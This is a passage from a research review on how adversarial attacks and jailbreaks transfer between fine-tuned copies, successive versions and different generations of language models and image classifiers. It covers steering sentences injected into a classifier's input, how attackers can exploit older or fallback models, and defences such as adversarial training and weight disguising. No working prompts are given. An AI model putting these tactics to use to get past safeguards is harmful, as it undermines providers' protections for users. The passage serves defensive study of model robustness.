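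A shared origin does not always determine how well an attack transfers. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) reports that "child" models inherit weaknesses from their "parent", but for two targets, attacks built on a surrogate with a different architecture did more damage than attacks built on a matching one. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, compared 60 detectors of faked images. Under one of two attacks, the transfer success rate was 21 points higher between detectors that shared the same kind of pretraining. Many of these pairs had different architectures and so could not have started from the same weights. Part of the effect may therefore come from what the models learned rather than from copied weights.

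### Jailbreaks that survive fine-tuning

*Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) found similar evidence for text classifiers. When a public model was vulnerable on a text, its fine-tuned descendants were also vulnerable on that text 79 percent of the time on average.

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same is true of jailbreaks. They fine-tuned each of eight public chat models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on five datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of maths problems. The fine-tuned variants still refused almost all plainly harmful requests. The attacker had the public model's weights but could not query the variants, and an attack counted as a success only if it worked on both the public model and the variant.

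Prompts prepared on a variant's true source transferred better than prompts prepared on unrelated models. The table shows results for GCG, a standard automated attack, and for a new attack that Tan and colleagues designed for this setting. Each figure for the variants is an average over five variants.

| Public model | GCG on the public model | GCG on its variants | New attack on the public model | New attack on its variants |
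|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45% | 24.4% | 87% | 69.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 24% | 9.4% | 82% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34% | 12.4% | 96% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 43% | 17.2% | 100% | 89.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 48% | 17.8% | 92% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 30.0% | 100% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 64% | 24.4% | 100% | 67.2% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 72% | 39.6% | 99% | 85.6% |

GCG's success rates on the variants were low partly because some of its attacks had already failed on the public models. Dividing its rates on the variants by its rates on the public models suggests that roughly 36 to 56 percent of its successful attacks still worked after fine-tuning, compared with 67 to 89 percent for the new attack. When Tan and colleagues ran GCG directly on the variants, it succeeded 30 to 70 percent of the time. A GCG attacker with only the public model therefore had 44 to 68 percent fewer successes than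 one with full access to the variants.

The choice of source model can matter a lot, as it did for another attack in the study, which the researchers prepared on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B and then tried on every variant. It succeeded 40.2 percent of the time on variants of Llama-2-7B, but no more than 21.8 percent on variants of any other model. On variants of Llama-2-13B, a larger model from the same developer and generation, it succeeded only 0.6 percent of the time. Some of that gap is due to general resistance, since the Llama-2-13B variants also resisted GCG attacks prepared on their own source model better than the variants of any other model did.

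With the new attack, knowing the true source mattered less. The true source was usually the best choice, but prompts prepared on the wrong public model often still succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. Prompts from Qwen-7B even worked better on a DeepSeek variant than on Qwen's own variant. Releasing the true source therefore adds less exposure than the rates in the table suggest.

The success rates also include some answers of little use to an attacker. Two people read 50 answers counted as successes from one Llama-2-7B variant and judged that 37 contained specific harmful content and 13 were vague or incomplete.

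### Why some jailbreaks carry over

Tan and colleagues found that the public model's internal states help predict which jailbreaks will transfer. They recorded the activations that each jailbreak produced in the public model and trained a linear classifier to separate the jailbreaks that also worked on fine-tuned variants from those that did not. They tested the classifier on a variant left out of its training. For Llama-2-7B, it was right about 75 percent of the time or more from roughly the 15th layer onwards, even when the held-out variant specialised in maths and the others did not.

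Their explanation is that harmless fine-tuning largely preserves the internal features that govern refusals, so a prompt that gets around those features in the public model also gets around them in the fine-tuned model. This fits Angell and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks transfer well between models with similar activations. But predicting transfer well does not prove that the classifier found its cause. Two classifiers that were more flexible than the linear one predicted transfer slightly better, yet attacks that used them succeeded only 2 and 3 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for attacks that used the linear one.

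In the main experiment, the new attack learned from four variants of the public model and was then tried on the fifth. Against a Llama-2-7B variant, it succeeded 59 percent of the time when it learned from one other variant, 65 percent with two, 67 percent with three and 69 percent with all four. Each rate comes from about 100 requests, so the later gains could be due to chance. The variants also did not need to resemble the target, since adding a second programming model did not help against a programming target.

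An attacker can fine-tune such variants or download other people's, so a company that publishes one more variant of a popular model probably does little to make this particular attack easier.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, separated the effect of sharing weights from that of sharing training data. They started with 25 pretraining datasets and, for each, three models that differed only in random seed. They made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same training examples in a different order. They then measured how often each of the 150 versions failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and compared the versions.

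| What two models share | Correlation between the prompts that break them | Same attack template works best on both |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained weights | 0.984 | 67% of pairs |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 27% of pairs |
| Neither | 0.779 | – |

Sharing data made little difference once the weights differed. The researchers repeated a training run with the same seed, data and starting weights, but small computing differences still led to different final weights. The repeated model's weaknesses matched the original's only slightly better than those of a model trained with a new seed did. Many of a model's specific weaknesses therefore seem to depend on the particular weights its training run produces.

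The strongest attacks depend less on shared weights. Chang and colleagues took the 10 percent of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on another. The prompts worked 99 percent as often if the two models shared pretrained weights, and 93 percent as often if they shared only the data. The models had at most 1 billion parameters. Those with shared weights had received nearly identical safety training, so they were probably more alike than a public model and a company's specialised copy.

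### A public classifier and its fine-tuned copies

*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) studied inherited weaknesses in Laya, a public model that makes decisions for other software. Laya reads a text, a question and a list of named options, and gives a probability for each option. If a company used it to sort support tickets, a customer could add a sentence to their ticket that pushes the model towards the option they want.

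Across five kinds of added sentence, the public model chose the attacker's option 55.8 percent of the time and a fine-tuned copy chose it 31.2 percent. These rates cover only inputs that the model had classified correctly before the attack. Attacks that worked well on one model also tended to work well on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across 45 attacks (1 would mean exactly the same order).

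The drop from 55.8 to 31.2 percent does not measure the effect of ordinary fine-tuning alone, because 109 of the copy's 2,818 training examples contained sentences that tried to steer the answer. The correlation does not prove inheritance either, because some sentences may work better than others on any model, and Khan and P did not test an unrelated one. Chang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 even between models with different weights and data, although they used a different measure and different attacks.

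### Training on the attacks

Khan and P also made a copy whose training data included 761 extra examples with one of five fixed attack sentences. Average attack success fell to 2.7 percent across sentences the copy had seen in training and others it had not. The sentences it had seen succeeded 0.7 percent of the time. Three kinds of unseen sentence succeeded 3.6 percent of the time, compared with 36.8 percent for the first copy. Accuracy on ordinary inputs was 89.0 percent, compared with 87.1 percent for the first copy.

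However, the training did not protect the model against changes to the characters themselves, such as invisible characters or lookalike letters from another alphabet. With these changes, the model still lost about 35 percent of its correct answers, the same as before.

The defence also protected less well against persistent attackers. In a related test, Khan and P trained a copy on four kinds of attack, including character changes. An average unseen sentence succeeded only 5 percent of the time, but an attacker who could pick the best of 34 sentences for each input succeeded 58 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent against the first copy. The defence is therefore most useful when attackers cannot try many versions and see the results.

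Tan and colleagues tested several existing defences against their jailbreaks. Adding 1,000 examples of harmful requests and refusals to the fine-tuning data lowered the attack's success by 3 to 20 points, depending on the model. A method that trains a model to disrupt its internal states when it starts to produce harmful text lowered success by 11 to 27 points. A filter for unnatural-looking text had no effect. None of these defences trained the model on prompts from the new attack, which may be one reason they were less effective than Khan and P's training.

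### Disguising the model before fine-tuning

Tan and colleagues also propose a defence for companies that fine-tune public models. Before fine-tuning, the company secretly reorders the units inside the network and rescales some of its weights, cancelling each change with an opposite one elsewhere. The model's outputs stay the same, but its internal states no longer match those of the public version.

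This defence cut the new attack's success rate from between 63 and 89 percent to between 16 and 34 percent. The researchers also simulated an attacker who guessed the secret settings at random and trained a model with each guess. On three of the public models, the best of ten guesses raised the success rate to at most 38 percent, and each guess took about 12 hours of graphics-card time.

The defence requires no extra training and has little effect on usefulness. Accuracy on maths problems was 29.3 percent with the defence and 28.3 percent without it. The share of programming answers with valid syntax fell from 83.1 to 80.0 percent on one dataset and from 100 to 96.1 percent on another.

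It is not clear why the defence works. Before fine-tuning, the disguised model gives the same outputs as the public one, so every jailbreak that works on one also works on the other. Any protection must therefore arise during fine-tuning. Reordering the units should not affect fine-tuning, since standard training would make the same changes to the same units in their new positions. Rescaling can affect it, because it changes the size of each training step relative to the weights.

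The defence may therefore work by making fine-tuning change the model in a different way, and the secrecy of the settings may matter less than Tan and colleagues assume. Testing the reordering and the rescaling separately would help settle this. Tan and colleagues tested the defence only against their own attack, so it may protect less well against others.

### Larger changes to the model

Further training can reduce inheritance, but the measured effect is modest. When Tan and colleagues followed ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers people prefer, the new attack's success fell by 5 to 13 points. The method requires a model that scores answers and a second round of training. Changing the learning rate or the number of passes through the data had no consistent effect on a Llama-2-7B variant. The attack's success was the same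 or up to 4 points higher with LoRA, which makes smaller changes, than with full fine-tuning, in agreement with the earlier results on images.

Merging several fine-tuned copies of a public release into one model does not reliably remove the weaknesses they share. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), one attack worked on many merged models from the same public release, although the individual fine-tuned copies were much less vulnerable to it.

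A company could avoid inheriting a public model's weaknesses by training its own model from scratch, but this can take more computation and make the model less accurate. *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness* (2021) found that on most of the image datasets it examined, fine-tuned models were more accurate but less robust than models trained from scratch.

### Can a company hide which model it used?

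Keeping the source secret takes no effort, but it may not work for long. Some companies advertise which public model they started from. Tan and colleagues cite research that identified the source of a fine-tuned model with more than 90 percent accuracy using only queries. A model's weaknesses can also reveal its source. Chang and colleagues picked out a model's pretraining run from 75 candidates 98 percent of the time with only 50 random jailbreak prompts. They tested this only on models with the same safety training, so different fine-tuning might make the match harder.

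*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that model-sharing sites let publishers say which model theirs was fine-tuned from but do not require or check this. A company that buys a fine-tuned model from a vendor may therefore not know which public model's weaknesses to test for.

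## Do attacks found on one generation still work on the next?

When a provider replaces a model, an attacker can try old attacks on the new one. Many still work if the provider made the new version by training the old one further. In tests on Google's Gemma language models, by contrast, few jailbreaks carried over from one generation to the next. But a new generation that resists old attacks can still be easier to attack with new ones.

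### Image classifiers that learn in stages

Some classifiers have to learn new categories after they go into use. In *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning*, Kim and Lee (2025) tested whether attacks on an early stage of such a model work on later ones. They trained a model on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories, adding ten categories at each of ten stages. They used the model from each stage to make adversarial examples, which they tested on the final model.

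The table shows success rates for four training methods, first with the single-step attack FGSM and then with AutoAttack, a combination of four stronger attacks.

| Method | FGSM, from stage 1 | From stage 9 | Direct | AutoAttack, from stage 1 | From stage 9 | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 69.7% | 82.2% | 83.6% | 64.8% | 66.3% | 92.8% |
| GDumb | 70.1% | 97.2% | 80.2% | 11.0% | 72.7% | 96.8% |
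| ER-ACE | 83.6% | 79.3% | 79.5% | 44.3% | 48.7% | 86.2% |
| ER-AML | 73.2% | 73.1% | 74.5% | 27.3% | 37.5% | 83.5% |

With iCaRL, which rehearses saved images so that the model does not forget old categories, an attacker whose copy was nine updates out of date lost only 14 points under FGSM. (The paper's text attributes the 69.7 and 83.6 percent to GDumb, but its table gives them for iCaRL.)

AutoAttack was the strongest attack when run directly on the final model, but its examples usually transferred less well. It stops at the first altered image that fools the surrogate, so many of its images may only barely fool it, and a small shift in the decision boundary would then make them fail.

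The columns are based on different sets of images. Kim and Lee tried the stage-1 attacks only on images from the ten categories the stage-1 model knew, while the direct attacks covered all 100. This may be why FGSM attacks from stage 1 did better than direct ones with ER-ACE. Kim and Lee also report no attacks from an unrelated model, so the results do not show how much the attacker gained from having an earlier version.

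The training method mattered more on an easier task, learning to recognize handwritten digits in five stages. FGSM attacks from the first stage succeeded 77.4 percent of the time with iCaRL, but no more than 8.7 percent with the other three methods. Even direct attacks on those three methods succeeded only 13 to 16 percent of the time.

### Why old attacks keep working on later stages

Kim and Lee give two causes, one of which is similarity. On the digits, a stage's attacks retained more of the direct attack's success the closer that stage's weights and activations were to the final model's.

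But attacks transferred better from the earlier model to the later one than the reverse, even though similarity is the same in both directions. With iCaRL, PGD attacks made at stage 4 fooled the stage-5 model 94.1 percent of the time, while attacks made at stage 5 fooled the stage-4 model 84.3 percent of the time. The other three methods showed the same pattern, with gaps of 1 to 6 percentage points.

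The second cause is that the model becomes more fragile. As it learns more categories it has to draw finer boundaries between them, and its loss changes more steeply with the input. Kim and Lee found that the average length of the input gradient on the digits grew from stage to stage.

This fits the formula for a borrowed gradient, ε × ‖g‖ × cos(ĝ, g), where only ‖g‖, the length of the target's gradient, changes when the two models swap roles. Suppose ε is 0.5, the cosine is 0.9, and an update increases the gradient's length from 4 to 5. An attack made on the old model then raises the new model's loss by 0.5 × 5 × 0.9 = 2.25, while an attack made on the new model raises the old model's loss by only 0.5 × 4 × 0.9 = 1.8. A provider that keeps adding categories may therefore make old attacks more effective, although Kim and Lee measured the asymmetry only on the digits.

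Three kinds of adversarial training designed for models that learn in stages all reduced the success of old attacks on CIFAR-100. In one case, though, FGSM attacks from stage 9 still succeeded nearly half the time.

### Updates that remove earlier protection

An update can also expose inputs that the old version protected, even if the new version is more robust on average. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, call this a robustness negative flip. (An ordinary negative flip is an unaltered input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.) They measure it as

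robustness negative flip rate = share of test images on which the attack fails against the old model and succeeds against the new one

The rate comes from running the attack from scratch on each model, so it measures how often an attacker who failed against the old version would succeed by trying again. It does not measure whether a saved adversarial example still works.

Angioni and colleagues took seven public CIFAR-10 classifiers, all trained to resist attack, and treated every pair as a possible update. Even when the new model was the more robust of the two, about 2 to 6 percent of images lost their protection, meaning that an attacker could get the new model to misclassify them but not the old one. In one update, the share of images that an attacker could get misclassified fell from 41.55 to 40.65 percent. Of the 2,000 test images, 144 gained protection and 126 (6.30 percent) lost it,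 for a net gain of 18.

The seven models came from different research teams and had different designs, so a provider's own small updates might cause fewer flips.

To reduce the flips, Angioni and colleagues fine-tune the new model before it replaces the old one. Their method, RCAT, minimises

γ × classification loss + α × distance from the new model as it was + β × distance from the old model

where the three weights add up to 1 and distance is the squared difference between two models' outputs. Training evaluates all three terms on an adversarial example made to raise their sum. The last term applies only if the old model classifies that example correctly, so the new model learns to copy the old one only where the old one held up.

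The table compares RCAT with simply switching models and with two other methods. PCT is an earlier method that preserves correct answers on ordinary images, and PCAT adds adversarial training to it. Angioni and colleagues added the ImageNet tests in the paper's 2025 journal version. Each figure is an average over the individual updates. The ImageNet averages printed in the paper do not match its results for those updates.

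| Update method | Flips, CIFAR-10 | Error under attack, CIFAR-10 | Flips, ImageNet | Error under attack, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch models | 4.9% | 39.2% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| PCT | 16.0% | 54.3% | 20.8% | 78.9% |
| PCAT | 7.1% | 43.6% | 2.5% | 52.2% |
| RCAT | 4.7% | 39.5% | 1.9% | 50.8% |

RCAT's advantage on CIFAR-10 is too small to distinguish from chance, since each flip rate has a standard error of about half a percentage point. On ImageNet, RCAT reduced flips in all four updates. When the researchers applied it to four updates in a row, about 2 percent of images still flipped each time, and they say it reduces the problem but does not prevent it.

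The damage done by PCT is the larger effect in the table. Fine-tuning a new version only to keep its everyday answers consistent, as customers might want, can remove much of its resistance to attack.

RCAT also makes the new model more like the old one, whereas a provider that wants new versions to resist attacks built on leaked predecessors tries to make the versions differ. The two aims need not conflict, because RCAT copies the old model only on inputs where the old model resisted attack. But Angioni and colleagues did not test whether saved attacks on the old model transfer better to the new one after RCAT.

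### Language models over several versions

Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Over Time*, followed three families of language models through successive versions: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 1 to 3, and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 to 3. They used three kinds of attack:

- For misclassification, they gave the models sorting tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, with altered wording in the instructions or the questions. The altered texts came from existing collections, prepared on other models.
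- For jailbreaks, they used three automated methods (GPTfuzz, PAIR and TAP) that refine a prompt using the target's own answers.
- For hallucination, they asked the models to choose between a correct answer and a plausible false one written by another model.

The misclassification and hallucination tests measure whether fixed attacks keep working on new versions, while the jailbreak tests measure how well each version resists a fresh attack.

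No family improved steadily on all three. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks better than the versions before and after it, but it did worst at classifying text. With altered instructions, it classified only 3.8 percent of film-review sentences correctly, compared with 55.6 percent for the June 2023 version and 43.0 percent for the January 2024 one. Much of this failure occurred even without the attack. With unaltered instructions it scored 18.9 percent, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers, and Liu and colleagues found that it often ignored the required answer format.

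The April 2024 version of GPT-4 was the worst of four at most of the sorting tasks, with or without an attack. The January 2024 version resisted jailbreaks best. The last GPT-4o version tested, from November 2024, resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessors but was no better at sorting.

Results for the open models were just as uneven. Among the smallest Llama models, Llama 2 resisted all three jailbreak methods best, and the basic version of Llama 3 was the weakest against two of them. Among Qwen models of about 7 billion parameters, newer ones were harder to jailbreak. The newest 32-billion-parameter Qwen model refused more plain harmful requests than its predecessors but fewer optimised ones.

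Safety training may cause some of the losses. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen 2 model on about 20,000 safety examples, it became much harder to jailbreak but did worse on three of the sorting tasks. They used one model and one dataset, so the result shows only that such a trade-off can happen.

They also repeated the sorting tests every week from late January 2024. GPT-3.5's results changed abruptly in mid-February, when OpenAI switched the general name "gpt-3.5-turbo" from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 one. A company using that name got a different model, with different weaknesses, without changing anything.

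### Jailbreaks across four Gemma generations

Unlike *Robustness Over Time*, *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* describes a test that replays jailbreaks that worked on one model generation against the others. The models ranged from Gemma 1 (7 billion parameters) to Gemma 4 (31 billion). A search program evolved a varied collection of jailbreaks against each generation, covering up to 288 combinations of strategy, text encoding and type of harm. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful. The program then sent each collection, unchanged, to the other three generations.

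The table gives the share of prompts that drew harmful content. The first column is for 400 standard harmful requests with no jailbreak.

| Target | Plain requests | Jailbreaks evolved on the target | Jailbreaks evolved on other generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 5.2% | 21.3% | 4.7–7.9% |
| Gemma 2 | 5.2% | 19.0% | at most 7.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 11.3% | 33.7% | 4.5–6.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 4.6% | 12.3% | 1.4–2.8% |

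Jailbreaks evolved on other generations succeeded less often against Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 than plain requests did. The comparison is rough, because the collections had a different mix of topics and many of the prompts were in encodings such as Base64, which could make a model miss the request. Even so, it suggests that an attacker gained little or nothing from the earlier search. The success rates also cover each whole collection, including prompts that had failed on the generation they were evolved on, so they do not show what share of the jailbreaks that worked on one generation still worked on another.

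Gemma 3 was the most vulnerable generation, both in all three runs of the search and with plain requests. The design change that made it the first Gemma to accept images may have disturbed its safety training, although Gemma 4 also accepts images and was the most resistant. The weak points changed between generations. Jailbreaks about cybercrime succeeded 83 percent of the time on Gemma 3 and 2 percent on Gemma 4, while those about misinformation succeeded 17 percent of the time on Gemma 2, 80 percent on Gemma 3 and 53 percent on Gemma 4.

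With only three runs per model, the differences between generations cannot reach ordinary statistical significance. The judge is another weakness. A larger model checked 46 answers that the judge had labeled harmful and gave 34 of them the same label.

The first version of the paper counted every answer that was not a refusal as a success. By that measure, 44 to 52 percent of replayed jailbreaks worked on Gemma 1 and Gemma 3, and 14 to 18 percent worked on Gemma 4. The revised version, from November 2026, counts only harmful answers as successes. It estimates that the first version overstated transfer by a factor of 6 to 16, because old jailbreaks often still got an answer but rarely a harmful one.

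### Prompts that still work, and models that get weaker

Prompts that people write by hand may last longer than evolved ones. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, sent the same 726 prompts, written by 26 professional testers, to two generations of four model families. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 4 percent of the text prompts and 7 percent of those with images, while GPT-5 did so for 26 and 27 percent. The rate for Claude Sonnet rose from below 3 percent in version 3.5 to about 20 percent in version 4.5. Mistral's Pixtral became less vulnerable and Alibaba's Qwen barely changed. (Elsewhere the paper puts the rises for GPT and Claude at only 8 and 10 points, which does not match these rates, though the direction is the same.)

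The newer GPT and Claude models refused outright less often, so more of their responses could contain something harmful. The testers had not tuned their prompts to one model, so the prompts had no model-specific advantage to lose when the model changed.

*REPRO* (2026) reports that jailbreaks found on xAI's Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with little adaptation. This finding is an impression from testing and was not systematically measured.

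Other studies generate attacks separately for each version, so they show whether versions become more robust but not whether old attacks still work. *JailMeter* (2026), which covers 11 jailbreak methods and 12 GPT and Llama models, found that attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found no such trend in three Anthropic models. Two automated methods succeeded in 5.76 percent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72 percent on the later Fable 5, and 8.19 percent on its successor, Fable 5.1.

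Most of the rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 came from one-shot persuasion, in which an attacking model has only one try at rewriting a request to sound reasonable. Its success rate rose from 0.42 to 7.63 percent. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may account for part of the increase. The three models also failed on different topics. Opus 4.8 was weakest on technical requests such as writing exploits, where attacks on both Fable models almost never succeeded, and Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation.

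### Why the results differ

Old attacks succeeded about 70 percent of the time in some of the image experiments and less than 8 percent on Gemma. At least three differences could explain this gap.

Whether old attacks still work may depend partly on how the provider made the new version. iCaRL continues from the previous stage's weights, while the Gemma generations differ in size and design, so one can't have been made simply by training another further. Shared weights also matter for jailbreaks, since models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights fail on nearly the same prompts. A language model that gets a small update might therefore keep many more of its old weaknesses than the Gemma results suggest.

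Retraining does not always stop earlier attacks, though. GDumb normally trains a new network at each stage on a store of saved images, yet FGSM attacks from its first stage succeeded 70.1 percent of the time. AutoAttack's examples succeeded only 11.0 percent of the time, perhaps because they fit the surrogate more narrowly.

An image attack keeps much of its effect if the new model's gradient points in roughly the same direction as the old model's, whereas a jailbreak depends on how a model processes a particular piece of text. Developers also train new language models to refuse known kinds of jailbreak, while the classifiers in the main CIFAR-100 experiment were not trained to resist attacks.

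Finally, the studies count success differently. An attack on a classifier with 100 categories succeeds if the model gives any of the 99 wrong answers. An attack on Gemma succeeded only if the model answered the request and the answer was harmful. The first version of the Gemma paper left out the second condition, and replayed jailbreaks appeared to work about half the time on two generations, much closer to the image results.

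No study seems to have separated these causes. A study could do so by making two successors to the same language model, one by further training and the other by training from scratch, and replaying the same jailbreaks on both.

### Old versions that stay in service

An attacker does not need old attacks to work on the new version if the old one is still available. In October 2025, NBC News tried one jailbreak on several OpenAI models, according to the copy of its report in the AI Incident Database. It failed all 20 times on GPT-5, then the main model in ChatGPT. It worked 93 percent of the time on the older o4-mini, which users could still choose there.

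GPT-5 refused all 20 times, but it may still have been vulnerable, since a model that complied up to about 14 percent of the time could plausibly refuse 20 times in a row. Even so, the gap between the two models is far too large to be due to chance. An attacker who could choose between them would have chosen o4-mini, so GPT-5's better training did little to protect the service as a whole.

ChatGPT switched users to the smaller GPT-5-mini after ten messages in five hours on a free account, or 160 in three hours on a paid one. An attacker could therefore reach this weaker model without choosing it, by using up the message allowance. Attacks on GPT-5-mini succeeded 49 percent of the time.

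The default version can also be an old one. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4, the general model name still pointed to the June 2023 version, which was the weakest of the four versions against two of the three jailbreak methods. Developers who wanted the more resistant January 2024 version had to specify it by name.

Providers withdraw old models, but often slowly and only in part. In May 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* that it would remove o3 from ChatGPT after 90 days and GPT-4.5 after 30. The change did not apply to the programming interface that developers use.

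A provider that must keep an old version running can put defences around it. Evtimov and colleagues found this more practical in deployed systems than making the model itself more robust. Engineers can update a separate filter as soon as they learn of a new attack, without replacing the model. The same filter could screen requests to every version still in service.
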